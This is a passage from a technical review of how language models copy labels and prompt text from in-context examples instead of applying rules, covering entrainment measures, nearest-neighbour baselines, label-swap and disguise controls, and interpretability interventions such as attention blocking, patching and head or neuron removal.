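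Two of the smallest open models had an obvious format problem. By the time their accuracy collapsed, 90% to 98% of their outputs were not valid labels. Invalid outputs lower the copy rate, so they need a separate count.

Rostami also trained small add-on networks, called adapters, inside Qwen2-VL-2B. With 16 examples, an adapter in the early layers raised accuracy on remapped shapes from 39% to 96%, while one of similar size in the last third of the layers lowered it to 8%. This suggests that the errors arise when the model combines the images with their labels, before it chooses an answer.

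### How much the prompt raises a probability

The copy rate depends only on the model's final output. A word can gain a lot of probability from appearing in the prompt without ever becoming the answer. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this gain contextual entrainment. For a token t (a word or part of a word), a context c and a query q, it is

```
rise(t) = log p(t | c, q) − log p(t | q)
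```

They also measured it in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

Their five models answered factual questions, such as what colour mangoes are inside. The question followed a related statement about bananas, an unrelated one about Canada's capital, or a single random word such as "Promotion". The word from the context became more probable in every condition. Its probability usually started at 0.001% to 0.1% and rose by a factor of 10 to 100, to about 10% at most. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

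A distracting statement can greatly raise a wrong answer's logit without changing the model's top answer. On questions about capital cities, such a statement raised the wrong city's logit in Llama-3.1-8B from 8.75 to 12.99 and improved the city's average rank among possible next tokens from about 1,757th to 38th. The correct capital stayed in first place, and its logit also rose, from 19.51 to 20.68. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the remaining gap of 7.69 means that the correct city was still typically about 2,200 times as probable as the wrong one.

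The comparison that matters is

```
relative rise = rise(copied text) − rise(correct answer)
```

Here the difference is 4.24 − 1.17 = 3.07, so the context shifted the odds towards the wrong city by a factor of about 21. This gives the direction of the shift, but the output still depends on which answer is more probable at the end. Comparing only those two answers also gives a copy probability between 0 and 1.

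A tester who doesn't also measure how much the correct answer's probability rises could mistake a general effect of the context for copying. Asked to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of", Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" until a sentence about Russian showed that the question was about languages. Labelled examples have a similar effect when they show which labels are allowed. In a four-class test by Liu, Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct label a probability of 0.2% without examples, although it usually ranked that label first among the four. Balanced examples raised the probability to 56%. A wrong label could also gain a lot of probability just because it is one of the allowed labels shown in the prompt.

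### Whole sentences and larger models

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended the measure to whole sentences and tested 26 models from seven families. For a sentence s with L tokens, they average the rise over the tokens:

```
sentence rise = (1/L) · Σᵢ [ log p(sᵢ | c, q, s₁…sᵢ₋₁) − log p(sᵢ | q, s₁…sᵢ₋₁) ]
```

A sentence in the prompt became more probable as an answer, even when it was false.

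The average log-probability of a sentence can be misleading because each token's probability is calculated as if the model had already written the tokens before it. If the prompt contains "Paris is part of France", then "France" is easy to predict after "Paris is part of", but the model may never start that sentence. Suppose the first of six tokens has a probability of 0.1% and the other five have 99% each. The average log-probability is −1.16, equivalent to 31% per token, but the model would write the full sentence less than once in 1,000 attempts.

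Sentences that were not in the prompt also became more probable. In the largest models, even one that didn't answer the question rose by about 0.8 to 1.0 per token. Some of the rise for sentences in the prompt therefore comes from shared topic or style. Subtracting the rise of a comparable sentence from outside the prompt gives a better estimate of copying.

The effect of model size on copying depends on what the context contains. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven older Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. Stating a false answer in the context increased that answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest model but only 2.30 in the largest. Including a random word increased that word's logit by 0.82 in the smallest model and 1.97 in the largest. In the largest model, the random word did not increase the correct answer's logit,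 so the random word also gained on the correct answer.

Liu and Chu found that the rise for opinion statements was modestly smaller in larger models, falling from 3.91 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. The rise also shrank with size for true factual statements, but it grew slightly for false ones, contrary to what Kukreja and colleagues found for single tokens. The two studies used different models and measures, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results. Neither result supports a general rule that larger models copy less.

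Liu and Chu also checked what the models wrote. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.4% to 44.7% after a true statement about something else, and to 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question. The instruction-tuned version lost much less, falling to 73.0% and 55.3% respectively. The models' behaviour did change, but accuracy alone can't identify the change as copying. When the context was the model's own earlier answer, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, even though repeating that answer word for word would have left it unchanged.

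### Heads that raise the probability of prompt text

Both groups looked for attention heads that cause entrainment. They gave every head a trainable on/off switch and searched for a small set whose removal made the model less likely to produce the text from the prompt than the answer they wanted to protect.

Niu and colleagues found 36 such heads for capital cities among the 1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B. For other kinds of fact they found between 30 and 110, and the set of heads differed from one kind to another. When they turned off the 36 heads, the distracting city fell back to an average rank of about 1,290th. But the gap between the correct and the distracting city grew to 13.20, wider than the 10.76 in the intact model with no distraction, so removing the heads did more than cancel the effect of the context.

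Liu and Chu found that, in each of six models, 2% to 4% of heads appeared in the sets for at least half of the 16 kinds of fact. Switching off these shared heads lowered the average sentence rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while switching off the same number of random heads barely changed it. Accuracy after a distracting statement improved only from 60.7% to 64.5%, compared with 77.5% without the statement.

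Switching off heads chosen separately for each kind of fact cut the rise almost to zero, but accuracy after a distracting statement reached only 62.1%. Those heads apparently also helped the model answer correctly, because switching them off lowered accuracy without a distracting statement to 70.7%. Even so, a model can lose nearly all of its measured entrainment and still make more than half as many errors as before.

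### Sampling and intervals

The copy rate also depends on how the software picks an output. If the last label has a probability of 40% and the correct label has 60%, always taking the most probable label gives a copy rate of zero, but sampling in proportion to the probabilities gives 40%. All the models in a comparison need the same setting, and taking the most probable label removes the noise from random sampling.

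The number of orders worth testing depends on the task. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), as prompts got longer, accuracy varied less across five random orders in classification tasks but more in reasoning tasks. *Seeing the Unseen* also found that order mattered less with more examples, though grouping them by label still hurt accuracy with 32 or more. In the classification tests of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation of the loss across orders was only about 11% of its average.

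Stable accuracy doesn't rule out last-label copying, however, so the tester still needs to compare the outputs for each query.

A paired bootstrap puts an interval around the difference between two copy rates measured on the same queries, for example with the nearest example last and with it first:

1. For each query, record 1 if the model copied only in condition A, −1 if it copied only in condition B, and 0 otherwise.
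2. Draw as many queries as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
3. Average their recorded values.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Gao and Gao use 4,000 repeats to compare margins with and without particular attention heads.

Pairing can change a test's conclusion. Suppose a model copies on 50 of 200 queries in both conditions, on 22 only in A, on 6 only in B, and on 122 in neither. The copy rates are 36% in A and 28% in B. The paired interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 13 points. Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give an interval of about −1 to 17 points, so the tester could not rule out a difference of zero.

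The bootstrap should resample whole queries. If each query ran in five orders, its five results have to stay together. Otherwise the bootstrap treats 1,000 related runs as 1,000 independent queries, and the interval is usually too narrow.

Resampling queries is also not enough to get a reliable confidence interval if the queries all share a few sets or orders of examples. Liu resampled the random seeds that determined the order of the examples, but with only 10 to 20 seeds, the intervals may still be slightly too narrow. If each query has its own freshly drawn examples, resampling the queries resamples the examples too.

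## Retrieved examples and the nearest-neighbour baseline

A deployed system usually searches its store for the examples most similar to the query, so the examples in the prompt are already related to it. Suppose the shop's software retrieves five messages for "The package I expected on Monday still isn't here." and four of them have the label "delivery". Someone could get the right answer by picking the most common label, without reading the query. If the model also outputs "delivery", it may be right only because the search found messages with the right label.

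The nearest-neighbour baseline predicts the most common label among the retrieved examples without using a language model, so it measures how well the search does alone. Some versions weight each vote by 1 divided by the example's distance from the query. If the search retrieves one "delivery" message at distance 0.2 and two "returns" messages at 0.5, the plain vote gives "returns" by 2 to 1, but the weighted vote gives "delivery" by 5 to 4. A tester should therefore specify which version they used.

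The full test has four steps:

1. Retrieve the examples for each query once, and save their order and their similarity to the query.
2. Record the model's answer without examples, its answer with the retrieved examples, and the vote on those same examples.
3. Split the queries by how many neighbours share the commonest label and by how similar the neighbours are to the query.
4. Swap labels among the examples, keep the texts and their order fixed, and run the model again.

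### How much of the gain the vote recovers

Mishra and colleagues applied this approach to three sets of hand-labelled political texts. The prompts held the 8 nearest training examples for sentences from party platforms (49 policy labels), 10 for news reports of US protests (5 labels), and 20 for reports of political violence in Pakistan (12 labels).

Their measure, weighted F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of it that are right with the share of its texts that the model finds. The weighted version averages these scores in proportion to how common each label is. The test scores were:

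| | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, definitions only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Mistral-7B, definitions and examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, definitions only | 0.485 | 0.652 | 0.704 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, definitions and examples | 0.570 | 0.639 | 0.806 |
| Nearest-neighbour vote | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

On party platforms, the examples raised Mistral's score by 0.147. The vote scored 0.111 above Mistral's score without examples, so it recovered 75% of the gain. On political violence, it recovered 93%. On the development data, which the researchers used to choose the number of examples, it recovered 74% and 88%. They left out the protests because the gain there was too small for a meaningful ratio.

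These percentages apply only to Mistral. The same calculation on Llama's test scores gives about 35% for party platforms and 55% for political violence. Llama scored higher than Mistral without examples, so the vote had a smaller advantage over it. The share recovered therefore depends on the model's score without examples as well as on the quality of the neighbours.

The percentages can also overlap, so they don't show separate shares of the gain. On political violence, randomly chosen examples raised Mistral's score to 0.635, a rise equal to 38% of the gain from retrieved examples. Added to the vote's 93%, that makes 131%. On party platforms, random examples didn't raise Mistral's score at all.

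Removing examples with a similarity of 0.85 or more changed the scores by at most 0.008, so near-duplicates weren't the main source of the gain. But excluding examples from the query's own party platform lowered Mistral's score by 0.068, nearly half of its gain. A shop that tests its system on customers whose earlier messages are among the stored examples could similarly overestimate its accuracy on new customers.

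It is hard to tell from a single answer how a model chose it. One query from the party platforms was a sentence about everyone benefiting as the economy improves, and its eight neighbours had six different labels. The right label, for market regulation, appeared once, in fourth place. Mistral chose the label for economic growth, which belonged to the nearest example. It may have compared the sentences, repeated the first label in the prompt, or associated the word "economy" with economic growth. The neighbours' vote would also have been wrong, because the label for equality won a tie-break against the label for civic-mindedness.

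### When the neighbours disagree

The model and the vote differ most when the neighbours' labels conflict. In Mishra and colleagues' development data, the vote was right on 93.8% of party-platform sentences whose neighbours all had the same label, compared with 83.1% for Mistral and 89.2% for Llama. But in the quarter of sentences where the two leading labels were closest in support, the vote was right 28.9% of the time, compared with 47.6% for Mistral and 49.2% for Llama. The pattern was the same for political violence, but the gaps were smaller. On protests, the models tied with the vote when the neighbours agreed and beat it when they didn't.

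Wang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vote*, found a similar pattern in tabular data, such as medical or financial records. Using 19 datasets, they gave four models the eight rows nearest to each query and compared the models' predictions with a distance-weighted vote. The vote averaged 85.5% accuracy, and the best model, Gemma3-27B, averaged 85.3%. When only four of the eight neighbours shared the most common label, three of the models beat the vote, Gemma3-27B by 3.6 points. When five to seven agreed, all four models did worse than the vote, because they were wrong more often than right when they disagreed with it.

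Part of this pattern comes from how the testers split the queries. The vote is least informative on near-ties, so almost any other source of information will look useful on them. Testing the model on these queries without examples would show whether that source is its stored knowledge.

Similarity to the query matters too, but the evidence conflicts on how. Wang and colleagues found that, among queries whose neighbours disagreed, all four models did 1.6 to 9.8 points worse than the vote when the neighbours were in the most distant fifth. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, found roughly the opposite in text classification. Their three models agreed closely with a nearest-neighbour vote when the examples were relevant to the query, and tended to do better than the vote when the examples weren't relevant.

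Stored knowledge probably explains the difference. On movie reviews, Qwen-7B-Chat scored 94% with one retrieved example, while copying that example's label scored 68%. One example can't show both classes, so most of that accuracy must come from what the model already knew about reviews. A model is less likely to know how the columns of an unfamiliar table relate to its labels, so it has less knowledge to use when the nearest neighbours are far from the test input.

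Narnoli and Surdeanu also measured agreement on individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. This is better than comparing accuracy alone, because a model and a vote that are each right 80% of the time could disagree on up to 40% of queries.

### What matching or beating the vote means

A model whose answers match the nearest-neighbour vote isn't necessarily copying blindly. The vote depends on the query, because a different query would have different neighbours, so a model that finds the closest examples and reuses their labels would give much the same answers.

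Matching the nearest-neighbour vote doesn't rule out blind copying either, because the search has already compared the query with the examples. A model that ignores the query and repeats the most common label in the prompt gives the same answer as the plain vote. When all the neighbours have the same label, repeating the last label also gives that answer.

*In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) includes a control that replaces the retrieved examples with others from the same classes. The labels stay the same, so the plain vote doesn't change, but the examples resemble the query less closely. A model that repeats the most common label should give the same answer as before. If the answers change, the model is using the example texts.

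The shop could also write a prompt in which the most similar examples and the most common label point to different answers. It could include two messages about late parcels, labelled "delivery", and three about card payments, labelled "billing". For a query about a late parcel, a model that repeats the most common label answers "billing", while one that copies the label of the most similar example answers "delivery". A model can also answer "delivery" from what it already knows, so the tester should replace both labels with meaningless words.

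Beating the vote doesn't show that a model has inferred a rule. Suppose the vote is 95% accurate on the half of queries where the neighbours all agree and 50% accurate on the other half, or 72.5% overall. A model that follows the neighbours when they agree, and otherwise relies on stored knowledge that is right 70% of the time, scores 82.5%, ten points higher, without learning any rule from the examples.

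### Swapping the neighbours' labels

Swapping labels shows whether the model depends on them. Mishra and colleagues picked one pair of labels in each dataset, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and exchanged them in the retrieved examples. They then counted how often a model that had chosen one label of the pair switched to the other. On the test data, the rates were:

| Prompt | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
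|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, examples only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral, definitions and examples | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama, examples only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama, definitions and examples | 9% | 20% | 79% |

Swapping the two labels would always change the nearest-neighbour vote's answer, because each label gets the other's votes, but it would never change an answer recalled from the weights. The models change their answers only some of the time, so the labels do affect their answers.

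However, a model that repeats the last label or the most common label would also switch every time, so this swap doesn't show whether the model compares inputs. To test that, the tester has to change the label of one close example and keep the distant examples' labels unchanged, as Lyu and colleagues did with their planted copy of the query.

Another complication is that the examples-only prompts did not list the possible labels. If a query's neighbours included "assassination" but not "terrorism", the swap removed the first label from the examples and introduced the second. Label-constrained recall could switch for that reason alone. The fuller prompts also gave the labels with their definitions, which may partly explain their lower rates.

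### Definitions against examples

A model might follow the examples only because the definitions and the label names support the same answer. To test this, Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions and the examples' labels separately. The table gives Mistral's test scores, and its third column shows which label assignment counted as correct.

| Definitions | Examples' labels | Scored against | Party platforms | Protests | Political violence |
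|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Original | Swapped | Original | 0.466 | 0.515 | 0.455 |
| None | Swapped | Original | 0.439 | 0.488 | 0.407 |
| Swapped | No examples | Swapped | 0.325 | 0.349 | 0.245 |
| Swapped | Original | Swapped | 0.415 | 0.221 | 0.370 |
| Swapped | Swapped | Swapped | 0.529 | 0.567 | 0.739 |

Correct definitions raised Mistral's score by only 0.027 to 0.048 when the examples' labels were swapped. Swapped definitions had much more effect when the examples' labels matched them, which raised the score on political violence from 0.370 to 0.739.

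The scores for party platforms look more stable partly because the swapped pair covers only about 18% of those texts, compared with 87% of the protest reports. When the researchers gave every definition a different label, Mistral scored between 0.021 and 0.025 on all three test sets with the original examples, and between 0.485 and 0.704 with examples that matched the new labels.

The familiar label names helped the examples override the definitions. Replacing the names with neutral identifiers, while keeping the conflict between definitions and examples, raised Mistral's score for following the new definitions from 0.221 to 0.480 on protests, but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on political violence. Apparently, the names "protest" and "rally" accounted for much of the resistance to the new definitions on protests, while the examples mattered more on political violence.

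When each definition was moved to a different label, Mistral, given no examples, rarely followed the new pairings. It followed them on 3% of party-platform sentences, 11% of protest reports and 13% of reports on violence. An organisation that changes its definitions but keeps its old labelled examples can therefore expect many answers to follow the old scheme.

### Prompts with very many examples

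Retrieving examples can become almost unnecessary when the prompt is long enough. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested prompts with up to 3,000 examples. On bank customers' questions, with 77 possible labels, retrieved examples beat random ones by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. With 1,500 random examples, each label appears about 19 times on average, so some examples are likely to resemble the query.

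The researchers suspected that the model was doing its own search, using attention to pick out the relevant examples. Alternatively, reading many examples together might have helped it learn better boundaries between the classes. To test this, they restricted attention so that each example could use information only from nearby examples and the first group in the prompt. The query could still attend to every example.

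With groups of 50, the model kept 95% of its normal accuracy on the bank questions. Adding more groups of the same size raised accuracy considerably, even though the examples in each group had no more context. With groups smaller than about ten, accuracy was close to zero.

Bertsch and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having more relevant examples to attend to. Their experiment shows that distant examples don't need to exchange much information. But the query could combine evidence from all of them, so the result doesn't prove that the model relies on a few close matches. The model could also be recalling what it learned in pretraining about label names such as "lost or stolen card". The test would be more informative if it used meaningless labels and compared the model with a vote among the nearest of the 1,500 examples.

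Another of their results doesn't fit a simple nearest-neighbour vote, which would give the same answers whatever the order of the examples. On a dataset with 151 labels, grouping the 1,169 examples in the prompt by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points.

When a query was already among the 250 examples in the prompt, with its correct label, two long-context versions of Llama-2 gave that label about 98% and 99% of the time. This suggests that the models can find an exact match in a long prompt, though some of those answers may have come from recall.

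### Disguising the inputs

Meaningless labels make recall harder, but a model may still recognise the input. Two studies of molecules disguised the inputs as well to prevent this. The models had to predict a number, such as a molecule's solubility in water, from a string of characters that describes its structure.

In *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) combined three disguises: they hid the name of the property, reversed and rescaled the numbers, and replaced the characters in the structure strings with others. The replacement was consistent, so a model could still compare the strings and learn from patterns in them.

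One test of which disguises block recall used boiling points that the models had memorised. Among answers with a correct first digit, the second digit would also be correct about 10% of the time by chance. Without any disguise, it was correct 87% of the time. Hiding the property's name lowered this only to 83%, and rescaling the numbers as well lowered it to 27%. With all three disguises it was 13%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The stronger models could often recall the original value and work out the rescaling from the examples.

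The main experiment gave the models 1,000 examples and measured the correlation between predicted and true values. With all three disguises, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.35 on lipophilicity, a measure of how readily a molecule dissolves in fat rather than water. It fell only from 0.96 to 0.92 on solubility in water.

The high score on solubility may not require much understanding. A linear formula based on how often each character appears in the string scored 0.89, and averaging the values of the most similar molecules scored 0.81. On lipophilicity, the character formula scored 0.40, slightly above the disguised model. The prompts also told the models to find similar molecules and average their values, so it would be unsurprising if they behaved like a nearest-neighbour method.

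In a stricter control, Busch and colleagues applied a sine function to the solubility values, so that low and high values could become the same number. With the structures disguised too, three models reached correlations of 0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.49 for the nearest-neighbour average. This is good evidence that the models learned from the examples, though they may have done so by using a better measure of similarity, without inferring a rule.

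The first study found no sign of models reproducing exact values from its three older benchmarks. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) later tested 22 models on 12 datasets without examples and found significant recall of published values in 89 of the 264 model-dataset combinations. The number was 47 with the lowest reasoning settings. The first study's conclusion needed updating because 15 of the 22 models showed significant recall on its solubility benchmark.

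Four models then received 100 examples from each of three datasets, with and without disguised structures and property names. The disguise reduced the number of model-dataset combinations with significant recall from ten to three out of 12. Claude Opus 5 had the lowest median error on all three datasets without the disguise, but on none with it, and its error on solubility became 49 times as large.

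The disguise also prevents a model from recognising an oxygen atom or using what it knows about how certain groups of atoms affect solubility. On a dataset about how molecules interact with water, Kimi K3 reproduced none of the published values to three digits even without the disguise, yet its error was still 3.2 times as large with it. Most of that increase probably came from the disguise making the task harder.

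As a milder disguise, the researchers rewrote each structure as a different valid string for the same molecule. The models reproduced the published values about as often as before, so the rewriting did not block recall.

The shop faces the same trade-off. Replacing every letter in its messages would make them hard to recognise, but it would also prevent the model from seeing that "parcel" and "package" mean nearly the same thing. Accuracy could then fall because the model had lost either recall or the ability to compare meanings. For this test, the shop would do better to write new messages in ordinary language about invented products and departments, since the model could not have memorised them in training.

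## Separating copying from rule use, in behaviour and inside the model

Invented words can also separate a model that reuses the closest example from one that applies a rule. This is a shortened prompt from the made-up-word task of Yang and colleagues, with its lines in random order:

```
one fen = fen-um
small dap = dap-il
small many vok = vok-il-nak
many pab = pab-nak
big one zud = zud-or-um
big trum = trum-or
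small one gib = gib-il-um
big many wug =
```

Four lines of the prompt define endings: "small" adds -il, "big" adds -or, "one" adds -um and "many" adds -nak. Three lines show combinations, and the query asks for the missing one, "big many". A model that combines the definitions outputs wug-or-nak, while a model that copies both endings from the closest example, "big one zud", outputs wug-or-um. The words and endings change in every prompt, so a model can't memorise them.

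A model could use matched copying to find -or beside "big" and -nak beside "many", but it can't copy the combination -or-nak because no example contains it.

Researchers have some choice in which example they treat as closest to the query. Yang and colleagues picked the one that shares the query's first word, but "small many vok" also shares a word with the query, and copying its endings gives wug-il-nak. In a version of the task with real noun endings from Southern Quechua, the models did not consistently produce one kind of copy more often than the other. A score that counts only one kind can therefore miss some copying.

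### The margin and P(copy)

The researchers compare the probabilities of the correct and the copied answer in two equivalent ways:

```
m       = log p(wug-or-nak) − log p(wug-or-um)
P(copy) = p(wug-or-um) / ( p(wug-or-um) + p(wug-or-nak) )
```

If the model assigns a probability of 0.2% to wug-or-nak and 0.6% to wug-or-um, the margin m is −1.10 nats and P(copy) is 0.75. If the two probabilities are equal, the margin is zero and P(copy) is 0.5.

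Of the 17 open models tested, six had an average P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at or below 0.30, and three fell in between. Size doesn't explain the split, since Pythia-12B scored 0.80 and Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.09. The table shows six of the 17 models. "Ranks first" means that the correct form was more probable than each of the other three combinations of endings, which happens 25% of the time by chance. The last three columns show what the models wrote when they had no candidates to choose from.

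| Model | P(copy) | Correct form ranks first | Writes correct form | Writes copied form | Stops after one ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1% | 0% | 7% | 75% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.80 | 7% | 3% | 47% | 33% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.58 | 11% | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.21 | 69% | 30% | 4% | 63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.09 | 86% | 43% | 1% | 52% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 100% | 93% | 0% | 4% |

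OLMo-2-7B assigns a clearly higher probability to the correct form than to the copied one, yet it wrote the correct form on only 30% of prompts. This can happen because the two candidates both begin with "wug-or-", so the probability of that part cancels out of the comparison. Suppose a model begins its answer with "wug-or-" 1% of the time, and then adds "nak" with 90% probability and "um" with 10%. Its P(copy) is 0.10, but it writes "wug-or-nak" in only 0.9% of attempts. OLMo-2-7B usually failed by stopping after one ending, as the lines that define single endings do.

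A high P(copy) doesn't mean that the model writes the copied form either. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 0.86 but wrote it on only 7% of prompts.

The score also depends on the prompt's format. Replacing the endings with short codes left the six retested models in the same order but lowered Pythia-2.8B's P(copy) from 0.73 to 0.38, so it no longer preferred the copied answer. With the Quechua endings in standard spelling, where one token can include parts of both the noun and its ending, eight of ten models ranked the correct form first on at most 10% of prompts. A tester who calls a model a copier should also report the format.

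### Blocking attention

These scores show which answer a model prefers, but not which words in the prompt cause the preference. To find out, Yang and colleagues stopped the position where the model produces its answer from attending to chosen words earlier in the prompt. The words stay in the prompt, and the rest of the model works as usual.

Blocking the ending -um in the closest example raised Pythia-2.8B's margin from −2.1 to +2.6, so the correct answer became the more likely one. Qwen3-8B depended far more on the query, where blocking the word "many" lowered its margin from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines changed the margin by no more than about a quarter of a nat in any model, so the large effects don't come from blocking itself.

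The researchers define D as the size of the closest ending's effect minus the size of the query word's effect. A positive D means the closest ending has more influence than the query word on the choice between the two answers. D was positive in all the high-copy models they measured and negative in all the low-copy ones.

Blocking can underestimate a word's influence, because information from the word can still flow through other positions. In the Pythia models, a common low-precision number format exaggerated the effect of the closest ending by 13% to 62%, although it didn't change the sign of D.

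### Activation patching

A model might assign a higher probability to the copied answer because it doesn't register the word "many", or because it registers the word but can't produce the new form. Activation patching helps separate these explanations. An activation is the list of numbers that represents a word at some layer of the network, and patching replaces it with the activation from another prompt.

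In one test, the researchers run a prompt for "big one", a combination shown in the examples, and another for "big many", which is not shown. After an early layer, they replace the activation at "one" in the first run with the activation at "many" from the second. The patch succeeds only if the model then writes the complete form for "big many". For comparison, they also patch between two combinations that the examples show, such as "small one" and "small many".

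The Pythia models wrote the new form on 59% to 69% of prompts when an example showed that combination, but on at most 8% when none did. They could evidently use the requested word to find a combination in the examples, but could rarely construct one. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 91% of the combinations that no example showed, and OLMo-2-7B on 26%.

The comparison between models is less reliable than the comparison within each model. The researchers patched the same layer in every model, chosen because it worked best in Pythia-1.4B. In other models, the strongest effects came from different layers, so a low success rate may be partly due to patching the wrong layer.

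### Removing attention heads

The third intervention tests whether a few attention heads are responsible. For each answer, the researchers calculated how much every head added directly to that answer's score, then removed the five that added most. Removing the heads that added most to the copying answer raised the margin by 0.7 to 2.0 nats in several models, but by only 0.06 in Qwen3-8B. The preference for copying survived, and blocking attention to the words themselves had much larger effects. In some models, only one of the two prompt sets used to choose the heads yielded heads whose removal had a clearly larger effect than removing random heads from the same layers.

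*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) uses a fuller set of controls. The study selects five heads in GPT-2 small on one set of prompts and measures their effect on another. It compares them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers. It also removes the selected heads during an arithmetic task, because heads whose removal damages every task aren't specific to copying.

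Removing too few attention heads can make a mechanism look unimportant. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five heads most clearly involved in copying repeated text eliminated only 60.8% of the model's gain from the repetition. Removing the larger group they belonged to eliminated nearly all of it, although removing the group's other heads one at a time had almost no effect.

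### The order of events during training

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For OLMo-2-7B, they estimated when each ability passed a fixed threshold:

| Event | Billions of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Repeats the new word on 85% of prompts | 11 |
| Gets the first ending right on 70% of single-ending queries | 76 |
| Writes half of the combinations shown in the prompt | 224 |
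| Gets the second ending right on 70% of single-ending queries | 338 |
| D turns from positive to negative | between 336 and 630 |
| Ranks the missing combination first more often than chance | about 1,460 |
| Writes the missing combination unaided on 15% of prompts | about 3,590 |

On a new set of prompts, D changed sign in the same interval, and accuracy passed chance at about 1,790 billion tokens. The model had therefore learned each part of the task, and depended more on the query than on the closest example, long before its accuracy rose above chance. Even at 3,900 billion tokens, it wrote the missing form on only 17% of prompts.

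Part of the delay comes from the accuracy measure. By 630 billion tokens, the correct and copied answers were about equally probable, yet the correct one ranked first among the four combinations on fewer than a quarter of prompts. One of the other two must often have ranked above it, which P(copy) doesn't measure.

This order doesn't always hold. When short codes replaced the endings, the same model passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, roughly a tenth of the training it needed with endings, and D changed sign at about the same time. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B directly on the original task, accuracy rose as D changed or slightly before.

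Seven of 17 training runs ended with above-chance accuracy. In all seven, D was negative by the first checkpoint that beat chance, but it didn't always stay negative. In one older OLMo run, it hovered around zero until well after accuracy had risen. None of the other ten runs kept a negative D.

### Suppressing copying and teaching the rule

If copying were hiding an ability to apply the rule, suppressing the copying should reveal the correct answer. Yang and colleagues tested this by training SmolLM2-360M further with a penalty on attention to the closest ending, applied to the ten heads that most favoured copying. Their attention to that ending fell from about 0.33 to below 0.01. P(copy) ended at about 0.56, close to indifference, but the model never wrote the correct form.

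The researchers describe the copying route as closed, but D was still positive, so the closest ending still affected the answer more than the query word did. Other heads, or less direct routes through the network, must have carried that effect. Closing the main known route didn't produce the correct answer, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every route were closed.

Practice taught SmolLM2-1.7B to combine made-up endings correctly instead of copying. Training continued from an intermediate checkpoint, with 3% of the text replaced by documents that define such endings and then ask for combinations. After a billion tokens, P(copy) was below 0.01 and the model wrote the correct form on 99% of prompts. After the same training without these documents, P(copy) was still about 0.84 and the model wrote the correct form on about 1% of prompts. Ordinary passages that define a term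 and later use it had no such effect.

The smaller SmolLM2 learned to write missing combinations even from practice documents that showed every requested combination on another word. After training on these documents, it wrote missing combinations on 65% and 77% of prompts in two runs. Training on documents that left a combination out worked little better, with 71% and 84%.

Success on this task didn't carry over to every other task that seems to need rules. Scores on five outside tests of combining instructions each changed by no more than three percentage points. Practising instead on exercises that define a label or term and then ask about it raised accuracy with made-up labels by 17.6 points on one unseen classification dataset and 3.7 on another, but left the made-up-word task unchanged. The shop would learn little from the made-up-word test about whether a model can follow a new rule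 for sorting messages, so it would be better to test such rules directly.

### Neurons that favour copied answers

Ali and colleagues had more success with suppression. They looked for "copying neurons", individual units in the layers that process each position separately, using vowel-counting prompts like the "Florida" one. Each prompt had two examples whose labels were both wrong answers to the query.

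The researchers examined the prompts on which the model gave one of the two labels. To score each neuron, they raised its weights from zero to their normal values in 20 steps and added up the effect on the gap between the probability of the copied labels and that of the right answer. They then removed the neurons with the highest scores. They chose the layer and the share of neurons to remove, at most 10%, based on accuracy on 100 additional vowel-counting prompts.

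The removal helped on some other tasks but not all. With one example in the prompt, OPT-350M's accuracy at capitalising letters rose from 24% to 51%, compared with 23% after removing random neurons. With two examples, GPT-2 small's accuracy at naming the next letter of the alphabet rose from 17% to 55%. Its accuracy at naming the right capital city with one example stayed at 11%.

These results are compatible with the failure of the attention penalty. A model has seen many capital letters and plurals in training, so it may already have a way to produce them that copying interferes with. If it has no working method, removing the interference can't create one. Better accuracy after pruning therefore doesn't prove rule use, because the model may be relying more on recall from its weights.

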